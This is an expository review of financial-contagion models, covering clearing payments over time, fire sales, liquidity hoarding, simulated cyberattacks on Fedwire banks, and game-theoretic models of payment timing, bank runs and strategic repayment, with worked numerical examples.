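The continuous version ends the day with the same result as a single settlement if each bank's debts fall due in constant proportions. If B's claim is 60 percent of what A owes for the whole day, it must also be 60 percent of what falls due at each moment. A then divides every payment among its creditors in the same proportions, whenever it gets the money. The middle row of the table is a simple case, and its results match the original clearing payments.

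The continuous version also shows the actual order in which banks run short. In the four-bank network, this order matched the rounds of the fictitious default algorithm when cash arrived steadily or with small fluctuations, but not in a simulated day with large ones.

Sonin and Sonin (2020), in *A Continuous-Time Model of Financial Clearing*, keep the single settlement date and use continuous time to model how banks could make all the payments that the calculation requires. They picture each bank as a tank of money, with pipes leading to its creditors. When the pipes open, every bank that has cash pays at the same speed and divides the flow in proportion to its debts. A bank that runs out passes money on as fast as it comes in, and a bank that has paid off its debts stops paying.

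In the three-bank network, suppose each bank with cash pays out 1 per second. A starts with 50 and receives 0.2 per second from C, so it runs out of cash after 62.5 seconds. From then on it passes on only what C sends it. B runs out after about 91 seconds. C finishes paying its debts after 100 seconds and has 6 left. By then A has paid 70 and B has paid 92, which equal their clearing payments.

Sonin and Sonin prove that the flow always reaches the clearing payments in a finite time, so in theory a regulator would not have to plan the payments one by one. The result depends on banks with no cash immediately passing on whatever they receive. Some of these banks eventually pay off all their debts, but Sonin and Sonin note that they might default in a real crisis if payments arrived in a less convenient order.

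### When a missed payment closes the bank

Rolling debts over makes less sense for loans that fall due months apart, because a bank that misses a payment in January may have closed by June. *Interbank clearing in financial networks with multiple maturities* (Kusnetsov and Veraart, 2019) models the closure using British insolvency rules, under which creditors can claim for debts that are not yet due and share equally with everyone else. A default therefore brings all of the bank's later debts into the calculation.

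This reverses the best case in the timing example. A has 50 in the morning and owes B 60, so it defaults at once. The 40 it would have owed outsiders in the afternoon now counts too, so B is owed 60 of a total of 100 and gets 60 percent of the 50, or 30. Kusnetsov and Veraart assume that outsiders take over a closed bank's remaining claims, so B gets nothing from C's later payment of 20. B has 80 and fails. Even if it received its 60 percent share of C's payment in time, it would have only 92. B's survival depends on whether A's missed payment counts as a delay or as a default.

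*Endogenous distress contagion in a dynamic interbank model* (2022) also treats a default on one debt as a default on all later ones. Kusnetsov and Veraart argue that Banerjee and colleagues' model, by contrast, in effect repeats a calculation for a single due date, because later debts play no part until they fall due.

Including later debts can leave the model with no consistent answer about which banks default, a problem the original model did not have, because one bank's default can help another. Suppose X has 8 in cash and owes 10 to outsiders today and 90 to Y next month. Y has no cash and owes X 4 today. If X stays open, Y gets nothing yet and cannot pay, so X has only 8 and must default. If X defaults, Y immediately receives most of X's cash and can pay its 4. X then has 12, enough for today's debt, so it should not have defaulted.

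Kusnetsov and Veraart solve this by keeping a bank in default once the calculation has put it there, just as a bank in liquidation cannot reopen even if its administrators later recover enough money. The analyst then always gets an answer, but has to specify in the model how banks enter default instead of working it out from the payments.

They also prove that treating all debts as due today can understate the number of defaults. The bank at the start of this section, with 10 in cash and a claim of 30 due next month, is an example. To avoid this error, an analyst needs to know when each loan falls due, but regulators often don't have this information. British banks report their exposures in five bands: no fixed date, less than three months, three months to a year, one to five years, and more than five years. They don't break down derivatives this way. A loan due tomorrow and one due in ten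 weeks fall in the same band, although in a crisis the difference could decide whether a bank survives.

### Giving banks time to pay

Calafiore, Fracastoro and Proskurnikov (2022), in *Clearing Payments in Dynamic Financial Networks*, study what happens if the authorities keep banks open. They call an early missed payment a "pseudo default". The unpaid amount rolls over with interest, and banks keep paying each other until a final date. The analyst looks for the payments that minimize the sum of unpaid debts over all periods.

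In their example, four banks expect money from outside the network, but much of it arrives late. If the authorities freeze everything at the first date, all four default, with 343.40 unpaid. If banks can continue for three periods at 1 percent interest per period, only one is still in default at the end, and it owes 10.51. This comparison overstates the benefit of the second policy, because most of the 343.40 was only late, and a closed bank's administrators could also collect it. The freeze would do lasting damage only if closing the banks destroyed value or caused other failures in the meantime.

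The result with one default is possible only if banks don't have to pay their creditors in proportion to what each is owed. If they do, all four banks are still in default after three periods, although they owe only 21.07 between them. Judged by the number of defaults, this policy is no better than the freeze, but the unpaid amount is about 94 percent lower.

Without proportional sharing, a regulator also needs to know who will receive money later to choose the best payments today. Suppose bank A has 1 and owes 1 each to B and C, which each owe 1 to D. C will receive 1 from outside tomorrow. If A pays B today, B and C can both pay D, and only A ends in default. If A pays C instead, both A and B end in default. Calafiore and colleagues prove that under proportional sharing, solving each period in turn gives the best result the rule allows, so no forecast is necessary.

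### Losses that grow with time

In the models so far, a late payment harms a creditor only if the money is missing when the creditor needs it. *Low-Rank and Graphon Limits for Dynamic Threshold Distress Contagion* (Feng, 2026) makes the harm depend on how long the debtor is in trouble. Each institution has a buffer against losses and pays the interest it owes in full while that buffer is above zero. When the buffer falls to zero or below, the institution pays only part of the interest, and its creditors' buffers shrink for as long as this continues. If the institution recovers, the losses stop, but its creditors do not get back what they have already lost.

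An institution can therefore get into trouble more than once. In one of Feng's examples, an institution starts with a buffer of 0.04 and earns 0.1 per unit of time from outside. Until time 1, a debtor in trouble costs it 0.2 per unit of time. The institution's buffer reaches zero at time 0.4, and it recovers at time 1.6. A second debtor gets into trouble at time 3 and costs it 0.3 per unit of time, which puts the institution back in trouble at time 3.7. A calculation that checked only the end of the period would miss the first episode.

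If many institutions start very close to zero, the same starting data can allow several outcomes. In an extreme case, the model allows losses to start spreading immediately or after a delay of any length. Feng calculates the outcome with the most accumulated trouble and gives conditions under which it is the only one.

Feng also applied the model to 116 European banks, using the government bonds they disclosed for June 2025. Four banks started below zero and four ended there, although losses had reduced other banks' buffers. When Feng lowered a common component of the starting buffers from 0.40 to 0.38, four banks again started below zero, but six ended there. The number of troubled banks can therefore stay the same while the system gets weaker. The bond holdings are real, but Feng chose the buffers and the speed of the losses, so this is a test of the method and not a forecast.

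Time also matters for the markdowns that lenders make before any payment is late. *A Moving Boundary Problem for Brownian Particles with Singular Forward-Backward Interactions* (Jettkant and Søjmark, 2025) models lenders who update these markdowns continually as the borrower's chance of default changes. Bad news about next month can therefore cause a bank to fail today, and good news can restore a loan's value. Earlier work on a version with separate time steps found examples with several solutions, but Jettkant and Søjmark prove that the continuous version has only one.

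### What these models still fix

Models that include time can show which creditors get paid first, how long a shortage lasts, and when someone could step in with a loan. Most of these models take the due dates as given. In them, no lender refuses to renew a loan or asks for its money early, and banks pay as soon as they can. Calafiore and colleagues prove that the best payments in their model never involve an unnecessary delay.

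Real banks choose when to pay, which affects the data as well as the models. Bech and Soramäki warn that the banks in their records timed payments according to the cash they had, and would very probably have chosen differently in other circumstances. A simulation that removes cash but keeps the old timing may therefore give the wrong delays. Banerjee and colleagues leave both strategic decisions about rolling over debts and the advantage of selling assets before others do to future work.

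In the three-bank example, early missed payments can be a misleading sign of how far losses will spread. If A must pay B first, A misses a payment in the morning but is the only bank that defaults. If A must pay outsiders first, it makes all its morning payments on time, but by the evening B has failed and C has no capital left. Lenders who watched for missed payments in the morning would panic only in the first case, where losses spread less.

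## Adding fixed rules for selling assets and withholding payments

In most of the models so far, banks do little in a crisis except pay what they can and mark down their loans. The simplest way to let them do more is to add more response rules. One common rule makes a bank sell assets when its capital runs low. Another makes it hold back payments or loans to keep cash, which economists call liquidity hoarding.

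### How a loss of 1 forces a sale of 19

Many banks try to keep their assets at a steady multiple of their capital. Suppose bank D has assets of 100 and capital of 5, so its leverage is 20. It loses 1 on a bad loan, which leaves it with assets of 99 and capital of 4. At a leverage of 20, capital of 4 supports only 80 in assets, so D sells 19 and uses the money to repay debt. In general,

sale = loss × (leverage − 1)

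A bank with a leverage of 10 would have to sell only 9 after the same loss.

Nobody loses money if D sells at the full price, but losses begin when the price falls. Suppose D's remaining assets are all corporate bonds, and every 10 that banks sell lowers the price by 0.1 percent just after the sale. D's sale then lowers it by 0.19 percent. Bank E has never lent to D or borrowed from it, but it has capital of 5 and owns 100 of the same bonds. It loses 0.19 and must sell 3.6 under the same rule. D loses another 0.15 on the bonds it kept and has to sell 2.9 more. These sales lower the price again.

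Each round is about a third the size of the one before, so the process dies out. In total, the two banks sell about 29, and the falling price costs them 0.5 on top of D's original loss. If the price were three times as sensitive to sales, they would sell about 97 and lose about 4.1, roughly eight times as much. An error in the assumed price effect can therefore cause a proportionally larger error in the estimated loss.

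The US Federal Reserve worried about this kind of damage in 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was close to collapse. Cifuentes, Ferrucci and Shin recount in *Liquidity risk and contagion* (2005) that the Fed wanted to protect the banks that had lent the fund a lot of money, and also firms that had no credit relationship with it but would suffer if it had to liquidate its positions.

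### Combining forced sales with unpaid debts

Cifuentes and colleagues added forced sales to Eisenberg and Noe's clearing calculation. Each bank must keep its capital above a minimum share of its assets, not counting cash. If it falls short, it sells just enough to comply, starting with liquid assets, whose price never changes. Only then does it sell illiquid ones, whose price is

p = e^(−α × S)

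S is the total amount of illiquid assets the banks have sold, and α measures how strongly sales lower the price. With no sales, the price is 1. If α is 0.01 and S is 10, the price falls to about 0.90. A bank that cannot comply even by selling everything has to close.

The analyst looks for payments, sales and a price that are consistent with one another. A lower price reduces what banks can pay each other, which forces more sales, which lowers the price further.

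Liquid assets can interrupt this loop. A minimum capital ratio of 5 percent is the same as a maximum leverage of 20, so D still has to sell 19. But if 15 of its assets were liquid, it would sell only 4 of its bonds, and E would lose 0.04 instead of 0.19. Cifuentes and colleagues conclude that requiring banks to hold liquid assets can be as effective at preventing contagion as requiring more capital, and sometimes more effective. Banks will not choose to hold enough of these assets, because much of the benefit goes to others, such as E.

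Cifuentes and colleagues also argue that earlier simulations found no significant contagion because they kept prices fixed. This is too sweeping, since they cite Upper and Worms's simulation of Germany, which found severe contagion in its worst case. But they are right that loans between banks are a limited part of most balance sheets, so a model that spreads losses only through these loans leaves out many possible losses.

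### When a bank starts to sell

Researchers have often tested selling rules on European banks. Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2015), in *Vulnerable Banks*, use a rule like D's, under which a bank returns to its old leverage after any loss. Cont and Schaanning, in *Fire Sales, Indirect Contagion and Systemic Stress Testing*, have banks absorb small losses and sell only when they breach a limit.

The choice between these rules matters a great deal for a bank near its limit. The table shows how much D would sell if the leverage limit were 25.

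| D's loss | Returns to 20 after any loss | Sells only above 25, then returns to 20 | Sells only above 25, then returns to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 1.4 |

After a loss of 1, D's leverage is 24.75, so under either version of the limit it sells nothing and E is safe. After a slightly larger loss, D sells either 1.4 or 20.9 of its assets, depending on how far the analyst thinks it would cut its leverage. The analyst can't tell which is right from D's balance sheet. A cautious bank might want some room below the limit, while one that expected prices to recover would sell as little as possible.

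### Rules for hoarding cash

Forced sales hurt whoever holds the same assets, whereas a bank that hoards cash hurts those who were expecting the money. In *Complexity, Concentration and Contagion* (Gai, Haldane and Kapadia, 2011), a bank that runs short of cash calls in its loans to other banks, which may leave them short too.

Suppose bank F needs 3 in cash and has lent 12 to bank G, which has 5 in cash. If F asks for only the 3 it needs, G can pay and the shortage spreads no further. If a fixed rule makes F call in the whole loan, G is 7 short and has to call in loans of its own. No bank has lost money on a loan in either case. In a stress-testing model for the Bank of England, Kapadia, Drehmann and colleagues found that reactions to funding problems could markedly amplify distress and might eventually cause other banks to fail.

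### An attack on one large American bank

In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) tested a hoarding rule on real payments. They asked what would happen if a cyberattack stopped one of the five most active American banks from sending money for a day. As economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, they could use records of payments on Fedwire, the Fed's system for large transfers. They also had data on each bank's reserves, the money in its account at the Fed, at the end of every day in 2018.

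Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion on an average day, and the five most active banks sent about half of it. Eisenbach and colleagues measured the effects only on institutions whose total assets they knew. These were about half of the participants but accounted for three quarters of the payments.

In the simulation, the attacked bank sends nothing but keeps receiving money, because Fedwire completes a payment as soon as the sender requests it. The bank becomes what Eisenbach and colleagues call a "liquidity black hole". After the attacks of September 11, 2001, payments similarly got stuck at banks that could not operate. Banks had much less cash then. According to Money and Banking's *Cyber Risk, Financial Stability and the Payments System*, they had $13 billion in reserves before the attacks and used each dollar about 125 times a day. In 2018 they had about $2 trillion.

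To simulate an attack on a particular day, Eisenbach and colleagues took the actual payments and deleted the ones that the attacked bank had sent. They then recalculated every other bank's reserves at the end of the day. A bank counts as impaired if its reserves are below

cutoff = average reserves over the past 30 days − 2 × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the bank's reserves normally vary from day to day. If a bank's reserves have averaged $10 billion with a standard deviation of $1 billion, the bank counts as impaired when they fall below $8 billion. Such a bank is still solvent and still has cash. Eisenbach and colleagues could not observe how much each bank wanted to hold, so they treated an unusually low balance as a sign of trouble.

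The researchers first assumed that all the other banks would keep paying as usual. In the 2021 revision of the study, an attack impaired about 6 percent of institutions on average, but these held 38 percent of bank assets, mainly because the largest banks send so much money to one another. The average share of assets ranged from 22 to 55 percent depending on which of the five banks stopped paying. An attacker who chose the worst day for a particular bank could do about 63 percent more damage than on an average day.

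The harm also varied across the country. In Ohio, where a few large banks dominate, impaired banks made up 53 percent of the banking market on average. Missing payments could become permanent losses, for example if the attack destroyed the target bank's records. For the worst-hit 5 percent of impaired banks, the missing payments came to at least 37 percent of their core capital.

*Cyber risk and the US financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), the journal version of the study, gives the average as 31 percent instead of 38, most likely because 38 percent includes the attacked bank and 31 percent does not. The introduction to the 2021 version states that 38 percent excludes the attacked bank, but the detailed results suggest otherwise. The range of 22 to 55 percent, which fits an average of 38, counts the attacked bank as impaired. Where that version clearly excludes it, the average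 for a one-day attack is "more than 30 percent". If the 38 percent does include the attacked bank, 31 percent is the better measure of how far the trouble spreads.

### What hoarding adds

Eisenbach and colleagues then let the other banks react. Each bank tracks how much more it has paid out than it has received since the start of the day. If this deficit exceeds the largest one it had at any minute of 2018, the bank stops paying everyone until the next day.

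The first banks to stop paying are those missing large payments from the attacked bank. This leaves other banks short, and some of them stop paying too. A bank waiting for money can't tell whether the sender is hoarding or has been attacked. Hoarding increases during the day because banks send more of their payments in the afternoon.

| | Other banks keep paying | Other banks hoard |
|---|---|---|
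| Impaired banks' share of assets | 38 percent | About 1 percent higher |
| Payments withheld by other banks, on average | None | 0.75 times daily GDP |
| Payments withheld by other banks, upper end | None | 2.5 times daily GDP |

Every row except the first shows a serious disruption from hoarding. An analyst who looked only at the first row could leave hoarding out of the model. The results differ because a withheld payment only changes which bank has the money. If one bank keeps $5 billion that it would have sent to another, it ends the day with $5 billion more and the other with $5 billion less. The bank that kept the money may avoid impairment while the other becomes impaired, so the share of impaired banks may not change much. But the payment still has not arrived, and someone may have needed it to complete a purchase or repay a loan.

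The disruption looks larger when compared with GDP than with normal payments. US GDP was about $80 billion per working day in 2018, so the average disruption of 0.75 times daily GDP is about $60 billion, or roughly 2 percent of what Fedwire carried. Eisenbach and colleagues put the upper end at 250 percent of daily GDP in a 2020 presentation, which is about 7 percent of Fedwire payments. The disruption was between 5 and 35 percent of the day's total if it includes the payments the attacked bank itself failed to send.

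Most of the withheld value was transfers between financial firms, such as interbank loans, and their share was higher than on a normal day. Eisenbach and colleagues point out that banks might handle these transfers through backup systems, because there are relatively few of them and many would cancel out. But much ordinary business depends on these transfers indirectly.

A central bank deciding how much to lend needs to know which banks are short of reserves. The value of the missing payments matters more to a company waiting to be paid. Whether behavior seems important depends partly on which of these measures an analyst reports.

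### When the attack hits a supplier or lasts for days

An attacker could also reach many banks through a company that serves them all. Eisenbach and colleagues used regulators' lists of clients to simulate an attack on a supplier of data and systems management to large and medium-sized banks. They assumed that the attack stopped all of its clients from sending payments for a day. On average, banks holding 60 percent of all bank assets became impaired.

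This figure includes the clients, which are impaired by assumption, so it is not directly comparable with the 31 percent for an attack on a single bank. It is probably too high for most outages, since some clients would have a backup or recover within hours. But it may also be too low, because no bank hoards in this scenario. If many large banks stopped sending payments at once and nobody knew why, the others would have more reason to hoard than after an attack on one bank. *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (2022) examines a real multi-day attack on a technology supplier, in which the clients' difficulties left other banks with fewer incoming payments.

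Baker and Lee (2026), in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, extend this approach to thousands of financial and technology firms. They rate a supplier's importance by adding up the importance of the financial firms that depend on it, and find that Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Apple are among the biggest sources of risk. They rate the financial firms with two measures, one based on payments and the other on the assets they hold in common, which could spread losses through fire sales.

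Eisenbach and colleagues also considered attacks on two netting systems, CHIPS and CLS, which each handled about $1.7 trillion a day. If CHIPS failed and banks moved all its payments to Fedwire, they would have to send extra payments worth about three times their reserves on average. For CLS, the figure was about two times. Banks would probably delay or cancel many of these payments, but the calculation assumes that they make every one.

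In a longer simulation, one of the five largest banks is out of action for up to five days. The share of assets at other impaired banks rises from just over 30 percent on the first day to almost 60 percent on the fifth. Restoring all the impaired banks' reserves to their cutoffs would take $122 billion after one day and about $1 trillion after five, more than a fifth of the Fed's balance sheet at the time.

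Here too, Eisenbach and colleagues assume that the other banks keep paying normally, even though over a third of those banks would be overdrawn by the fifth day. The banks even keep paying one that has sent nothing back all week. The researchers acknowledge that banks would be better off if they knew about the attack and stopped paying the attacked bank. Stopping those payments would reduce the damage, while withholding payments from every bank could increase it. The five-day figures are therefore most useful as an estimate of how much cash the Fed might have to supply to keep all payments flowing.

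### Results that depend on the cutoffs

The cutoff for impairment strongly affects these results. Eisenbach and colleagues also looked for groups of small banks that could impair one of the five largest if an attacker stopped them all. They found such a group among American banks with less than $10 billion in assets on 23 of 250 days, and on some of those days a single small bank was enough. Small banks could have this effect partly because a large bank's reserves were sometimes already close to its cutoff, so a small missing payment could push them below it. When they included American branches of foreign banks, which make large payments relative to their assets, the number of days rose to 180.

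The cutoff can also move in the wrong direction during a crisis. If the standard deviation in the earlier example rises from $1 billion to $4 billion, the cutoff drops from $8 billion to $2 billion, so more erratic reserves make the bank seem safer. In early 2020, the standard deviation of the largest banks' reserves roughly quadrupled. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee studied that period in *When It Rains, It Pours* (2025) and avoided the problem by basing the buffer on conditions on February 19, before the turmoil began.

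They estimate that an attack in late February or early March 2020 would have had about 50 percent more impact than in the rest of the year. They weighted banks by payments instead of assets this time, so the levels are not comparable with those for 2018. Again, hoarding only slightly increased impairment, but it stopped far more payments. In March, the value of missing payments was nearly three times that of other months.

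The hoarding trigger is the largest deficit a bank had all year, so a bank in February 2020 may be willing to run a deficit as large as one it would not experience until March. A bank that had one unusually large deficit will tolerate almost any deficit for the rest of the year. The trigger is also all or nothing. If a bank's largest deficit was $3 billion, it makes every payment when its deficit is $2.9 billion and none when it is $3.1 billion. A real bank would more likely delay its less urgent payments first.

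An analyst can partly address this by running the model with many cutoffs and reporting the range of results. For the selling rule, that means varying the leverage limit, how far below it banks bring their leverage, and how strongly sales lower the price. If a conclusion holds throughout the range, the exact rule matters less, although every run still uses the same kind of rule.

### Rules that do not change when others do

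A bank in the Fedwire model responds to other banks only through the payments it receives from them, so it ignores news. In practice, a sound bank that hears several others have stopped paying may stop too, long before its own deficit becomes unusual. Eisenbach and colleagues note that an attacker could publicize the attack and make even unaffected banks hoard, which would cause larger disruptions than the researchers simulated.

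News can also calm banks. *Money and Banking* argues that the Fed should tell all banks about the attack, offer them unlimited loans and suspend the rule that requires them to hold a minimum of liquid assets. If banks knew in advance that the Fed would do this, they would have less reason to hoard. But the model's hoarding trigger, which *Money and Banking* calls a "simple mechanical rule", would not change. A regulator who used the model to test such an announcement would wrongly conclude that it had no effect on banks' willingness to pay.

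Selling rules have the same limitation. Bank E waits until its own losses force it to sell. If it knew that D was about to sell 19, it could sell first and get a better price, but then D would get a worse one. The price formula also assumes that buyers always want the same amount of bonds at a given price. In a panic, buyers might wait for the price to fall further, and a wealthy investor might step in early to buy bonds cheaply.

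Authorities sometimes change the rules too. British life insurers normally had to show that they could survive a further 25 percent fall in the stock market. Regulators suspended this test for several weeks after September 11, 2001, and relaxed it when share prices fell again in 2002, because insurers trying to pass it would have had to sell shares into a falling market. A model that kept the test in force would have predicted sales that the regulators had acted to prevent.

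## Letting institutions choose their response

A bank that follows a fixed rule does the same thing whatever it expects other banks to do. An analyst can instead give each bank a goal, such as keeping its costs low, and let it choose the best action given what it expects the others to do. The analyst then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no bank would want to change if the others kept theirs. The same debts and shock can lead to several equilibria.

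### Paying early or late

Bech and Garratt (2003), in *The intraday liquidity management game*, used this approach to explain why banks delay payments. Bech (2008), in *Intraday Liquidity Management*, gives a simple version with two banks. Each has to send the other $1 today, and neither has any cash. If both pay in the morning, the payments cancel out. A bank that pays in the morning while the other waits has to borrow from the central bank for a fee. A bank that waits until the afternoon avoids the fee but annoys its customer, which has a cost too. Bech sets the fee at 5 cents and the cost of delay at 2 cents:

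| | Bank B pays early | Bank B pays late |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A pays early | A loses 0, B loses 0 | A loses 5, B loses 2 |
| Bank A pays late | A loses 2, B loses 5 | A loses 2, B loses 2 |

If both banks pay early, neither wants to switch, because paying late would cost it 2 instead of 0. (Bech's text puts this cost at 5, but the table in the same article shows 2.) If both pay late, neither wants to switch, because paying early would cost it 5 instead of 2. Both outcomes are equilibria, although the first is better for everyone. If the fee were only 1 cent, less than the cost of delay, each bank would pay early whatever the other did.

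A bank's choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks the other bank is to wait. Paying late always costs 2 cents, while paying early costs, on average, 5 cents times that chance. Paying early is cheaper only if the chance is below 40 percent. A bank that had no idea and assumed even odds would wait, but with a fee of 3 cents it would pay early.

Bech and Garratt also studied the case where neither bank knows whether the other has a payment to send that morning. With the same costs, paying early is an equilibrium only if the chance that the other bank has a payment to send is at least 60 percent.

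In most countries, banks borrow from the central bank against collateral instead of paying a fee. Suppose tying up collateral costs each of two banks 5 cents per half day. If both pay early, each loses 5. If both wait, each loses 7. If one waits while the other pays early, the one that waits loses 2 and the other loses 10. Each bank loses less by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and lose 7 instead of 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Bech shows that a mechanism for offsetting payments in the morning, similar to the Danish algorithm, would make paying early an equilibrium again.

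Some evidence suggests that banks respond to such incentives. In 1999, Switzerland's central bank began lending to banks during the day, and the share of payments settled by noon rose from a third to a half. *Intraday Liquidity Around the World* (2021) finds that the amount of cash banks use to make payments varies with how well they coordinate and with incentives to pay early. These findings fit the model but are not a close test of it, because nobody can observe what a delay costs a bank.

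### Bank runs

Diamond and Dybvig applied similar reasoning to depositors in their 1983 paper *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*. Suppose 100 people each deposit €1, and their bank invests the money in a project that will pay €2 per euro next year, but only €1 per euro if the bank ends it today. Depositors can withdraw €1.10 today or wait until next year and share whatever is left.

If only the 20 people who need cash withdraw, the bank takes €22 out of the project. The other €78 grows to €156, and the remaining 80 depositors get €1.95 each, so they are right to wait. But if everyone asks for €1.10 today, the bank runs out of money after paying about 90 people. Anyone who waits gets nothing, so it makes sense to join the queue. Waiting is better as long as fewer than about 82 people withdraw.

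Deposit insurance eliminates the run because depositors who are sure of getting their money back have no reason to rush to withdraw it. If everyone trusts the insurer to pay, it may never have to.

### How private information can select one outcome

Diamond and Dybvig's model shows that a run is possible but not when to expect one. Goldstein and Pauzner addressed this in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (2005) by giving each depositor slightly different information about the bank's investments. A depositor with terrible news withdraws whatever the others do. One with slightly better news also withdraws, knowing that some others have probably seen terrible news and will withdraw. The same reasoning works in reverse, starting with depositors whose news is so good that they would always stay. The two chains of reasoning meet at a cutoff, which leaves only one equilibrium,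 where depositors run if their news is worse than the cutoff and wait if it is better.

A depositor exactly at the cutoff cannot tell whether most others have seen better or worse news, and so treats every possible number of withdrawals as equally likely. In the example, if depositors care only about the average amount they will get, the cutoff is a project value of about €1.56 per euro next year. They wait if the value is €2 but run if it is €1.50, even though each of the 80 would then get about €1.46 if they all waited.

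The cutoff also depends on what the bank promises. If it promised €1 today instead of €1.10, nobody who could wait would run unless the project was worth less than €1. But people who needed their money early would get less. A regulator could use a model like this to compare promises, which would be impossible if the model allowed a run at any time.

The same logic applies to the payment game. If each bank had slightly different information about the fee, it would pay early when the fee seemed to be below 4 cents, the point at which a bank that assumes even odds is indifferent, and late when it seemed higher. But this selects a single equilibrium only if private information matters enough. Several equilibria can return if banks rely mainly on the same public news.

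### Choosing which debts to pay or cancel

Several researchers have added choices to Eisenberg and Noe's clearing model. *Strategic Payments in Financial Networks* (Bertschinger, Hoefer and Schmand, 2019) lets a firm that cannot pay everyone choose whom to pay first. The firm must still pay out all the money it has until its debts are settled, and it tries to maximize the money it receives.

Suppose firm A has 10 and owes 10 to B and 20 to C, while B has nothing and owes 10 to A. If A pays C first, it has nothing left for B. If A pays B first, B uses the 10 to repay A, and A can then pay it to C. C gets 10 either way, but paying B first settles 20 of A's debts instead of 10 and lets B avoid default. Under proportional sharing, A would settle 15.

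Bertschinger and colleagues find that only insolvent firms have a choice, because a solvent firm pays everyone in full. If firms can divide their money among creditors unit by unit, there is always an equilibrium that maximizes the firms' total assets, and a central authority could find it quickly. But other equilibria can be far worse, because keeping money moving around a cycle of debts may require several firms to change their priorities together. If firms have to rank whole debts and pay them one at a time, there may be no equilibrium at all.

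In *Network-Aware Strategies in Financial Systems*, Papp and Wattenhofer (2020) let a bank cancel a debt another bank owes it, give money to another bank, add its own funds or change the order in which it pays. Their networks include credit default swaps, contracts that pay the holder if a particular bank defaults. These swaps can make cancelling a debt profitable.

In one example, bank U has assets of 1 and owes 1 each to bank V and another creditor. Bank W owes 1, and its only income is a swap that pays 1 if U can repay only half its debts. V has a swap that pays 2 if W defaults completely. If V keeps its claim on U, U pays half of it, W's swap pays out and keeps W solvent, and V ends up with 0.5. If V cancels the claim, U can pay its other creditor in full. W then gets nothing from its swap and defaults, so V collects 2.

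Papp and Wattenhofer also construct a prisoner's dilemma between two creditors of the same bank. If both cancel their claims, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets about 2.7. But if only one cancels, it gets 1.5 and the other gets 4, so neither cancels. These networks show that such choices can arise, but not how often real banks face them.

The credit freezes that Jackson and Pernoud study look similar, but the banks in their model make no choices. "Equilibrium" there means only that the banks' values are consistent with one another. Suppose four banks in a ring each have 4 and owe 10 to the next, and a bank that cannot pay in full pays nothing. Either all of them pay or none can, as in the earlier example of self-fulfilling defaults.

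Only the regulator has a choice. It can lend 6 to one bank, which can then pay its debt of 10. Each bank in the ring then pays the next, so the first bank gets 10 back and can repay the loan. When cycles overlap, the cheapest rescue is much harder to find, but Jackson and Pernoud prove that it never costs more than half of the banks' total shortfall.

### Keeping cash that could go to creditors

None of these network games lets a bank refuse to pay debts when it has the money. El Kaissi (2026), in *Strategic Repayment and Latent Fragility in Financial Networks*, adds this option. Each bank decides how much to pay in the morning and how much to keep in case it needs cash later, for example because someone demands collateral. Delaying a payment costs it interest and some of its reputation. The amount it wants to keep is

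desired reserve = h + v × missing receipts

Here h is the amount the bank keeps when everyone pays it, and v is the extra amount it wants to keep for each unit it is owed but doesn't receive.

In one example, a bank has £45 in cash, expects £80 from others and owes £100. If all £80 arrives, it pays in full. If only £65 arrives, it has £110 and could still pay in full, but it wants to keep about £12, so it pays only £98. Once a bank starts holding back payments, each further pound it fails to receive reduces its own payments by 1 + v pounds, or about £1.29 in this example.

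El Kaissi then considers a network of four banks, including two dealers that owe each other £100 million and £95 million. If each dealer expects the other to pay, both pay in full. If neither does, neither pays anything, because each has £32 million available and wants to keep more than that. This delays £233 million of the £255 million due that morning, although the banks eventually pay it all. Eisenberg and Noe's calculation has only one solution for this network, in which everyone pays on time. Giving one dealer just over £10 million in extra cash would rule out the freeze. El Kaissi chose the balances for illustration, so they do not show how common such freezes would be.

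### When participants cut or redraw links

Banks can also change whom they deal with. *Debt Swapping for Risk Mitigation in Financial Networks* (Papp and Wattenhofer, 2021) lets two creditors exchange debts of equal size that others owe them. The paper proves that such a swap can never make both creditors receive more if no shock occurs, or if every bank loses the same share of its funds. But it can protect both against a shock that hits where it would harm them most.

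Suppose two banks each expect a payment of 2, each from a different source. If they swap half their claims, the failure of either source affects both banks, but it costs each of them 1 instead of costing one of them 2. Papp and Wattenhofer show that a swap can help the two banks involved but leave others more exposed.

The pattern of links can also change the number of equilibria. In another of El Kaissi's examples, four banks with fixed totals have three equilibria when their debts are spread evenly and nine when the debts are concentrated in two closely linked pairs. In some of the nine, one pair freezes while the other pays. El Kaissi imposes the new pattern rather than letting the banks choose it.

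Epidemic researchers have studied what can happen when participants change their links as trouble spreads. In the model from *Epidemic Dynamics on an Adaptive Network* (Gross, D'Lima and Blasius, 2006), healthy people can cut their links to sick people and replace them with links to other healthy people. People who recover can catch the disease again.

Suppose people have 20 contacts on average and stay sick for about ten days. A sick person infects each healthy contact at a rate of 0.019 per day (about 2 percent), and healthy contacts cut their links to the sick person at a rate of 0.3 per day (about 30 percent). Each early case then infects an average of 0.95 other people, so a small outbreak dies out. If no one cut links, each early case would infect 3.8 people on average.

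But Gross and colleagues' equations have a second stable outcome for the same rates, in which about 60 percent of people are sick. The healthy people have redirected so many links to one another that they have about 29 contacts each, while sick people have about 14. Anyone who falls sick therefore starts with many healthy contacts to infect. Cutting links makes it harder for an outbreak to start but can also create the tightly connected groups that keep a large one going.

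Something similar could happen if lenders moved their money from weak banks to the few that still looked safe. Each lender would reduce its own risk, but one of those banks might then fail with far more creditors than before. The comparison is imperfect because a bank cannot always cancel a loan the way a person can avoid a sick friend.

### The price of realism

Models that let institutions choose are hard to compute. Two banks in Bech's game have four possible combinations of choices. Three banks have 64, because each can pay one of the others early and the other late. Four have 4,096, and ten have more than a billion billion billion. Fedwire had over 7,000 participants when Bech was writing. Shortcuts exist for some networks, but Bertschinger and colleagues prove that finding even one firm's best choice is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Credit default swaps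 make even the clearing payments hard to calculate, as *Financial Network Games* (2021) notes.

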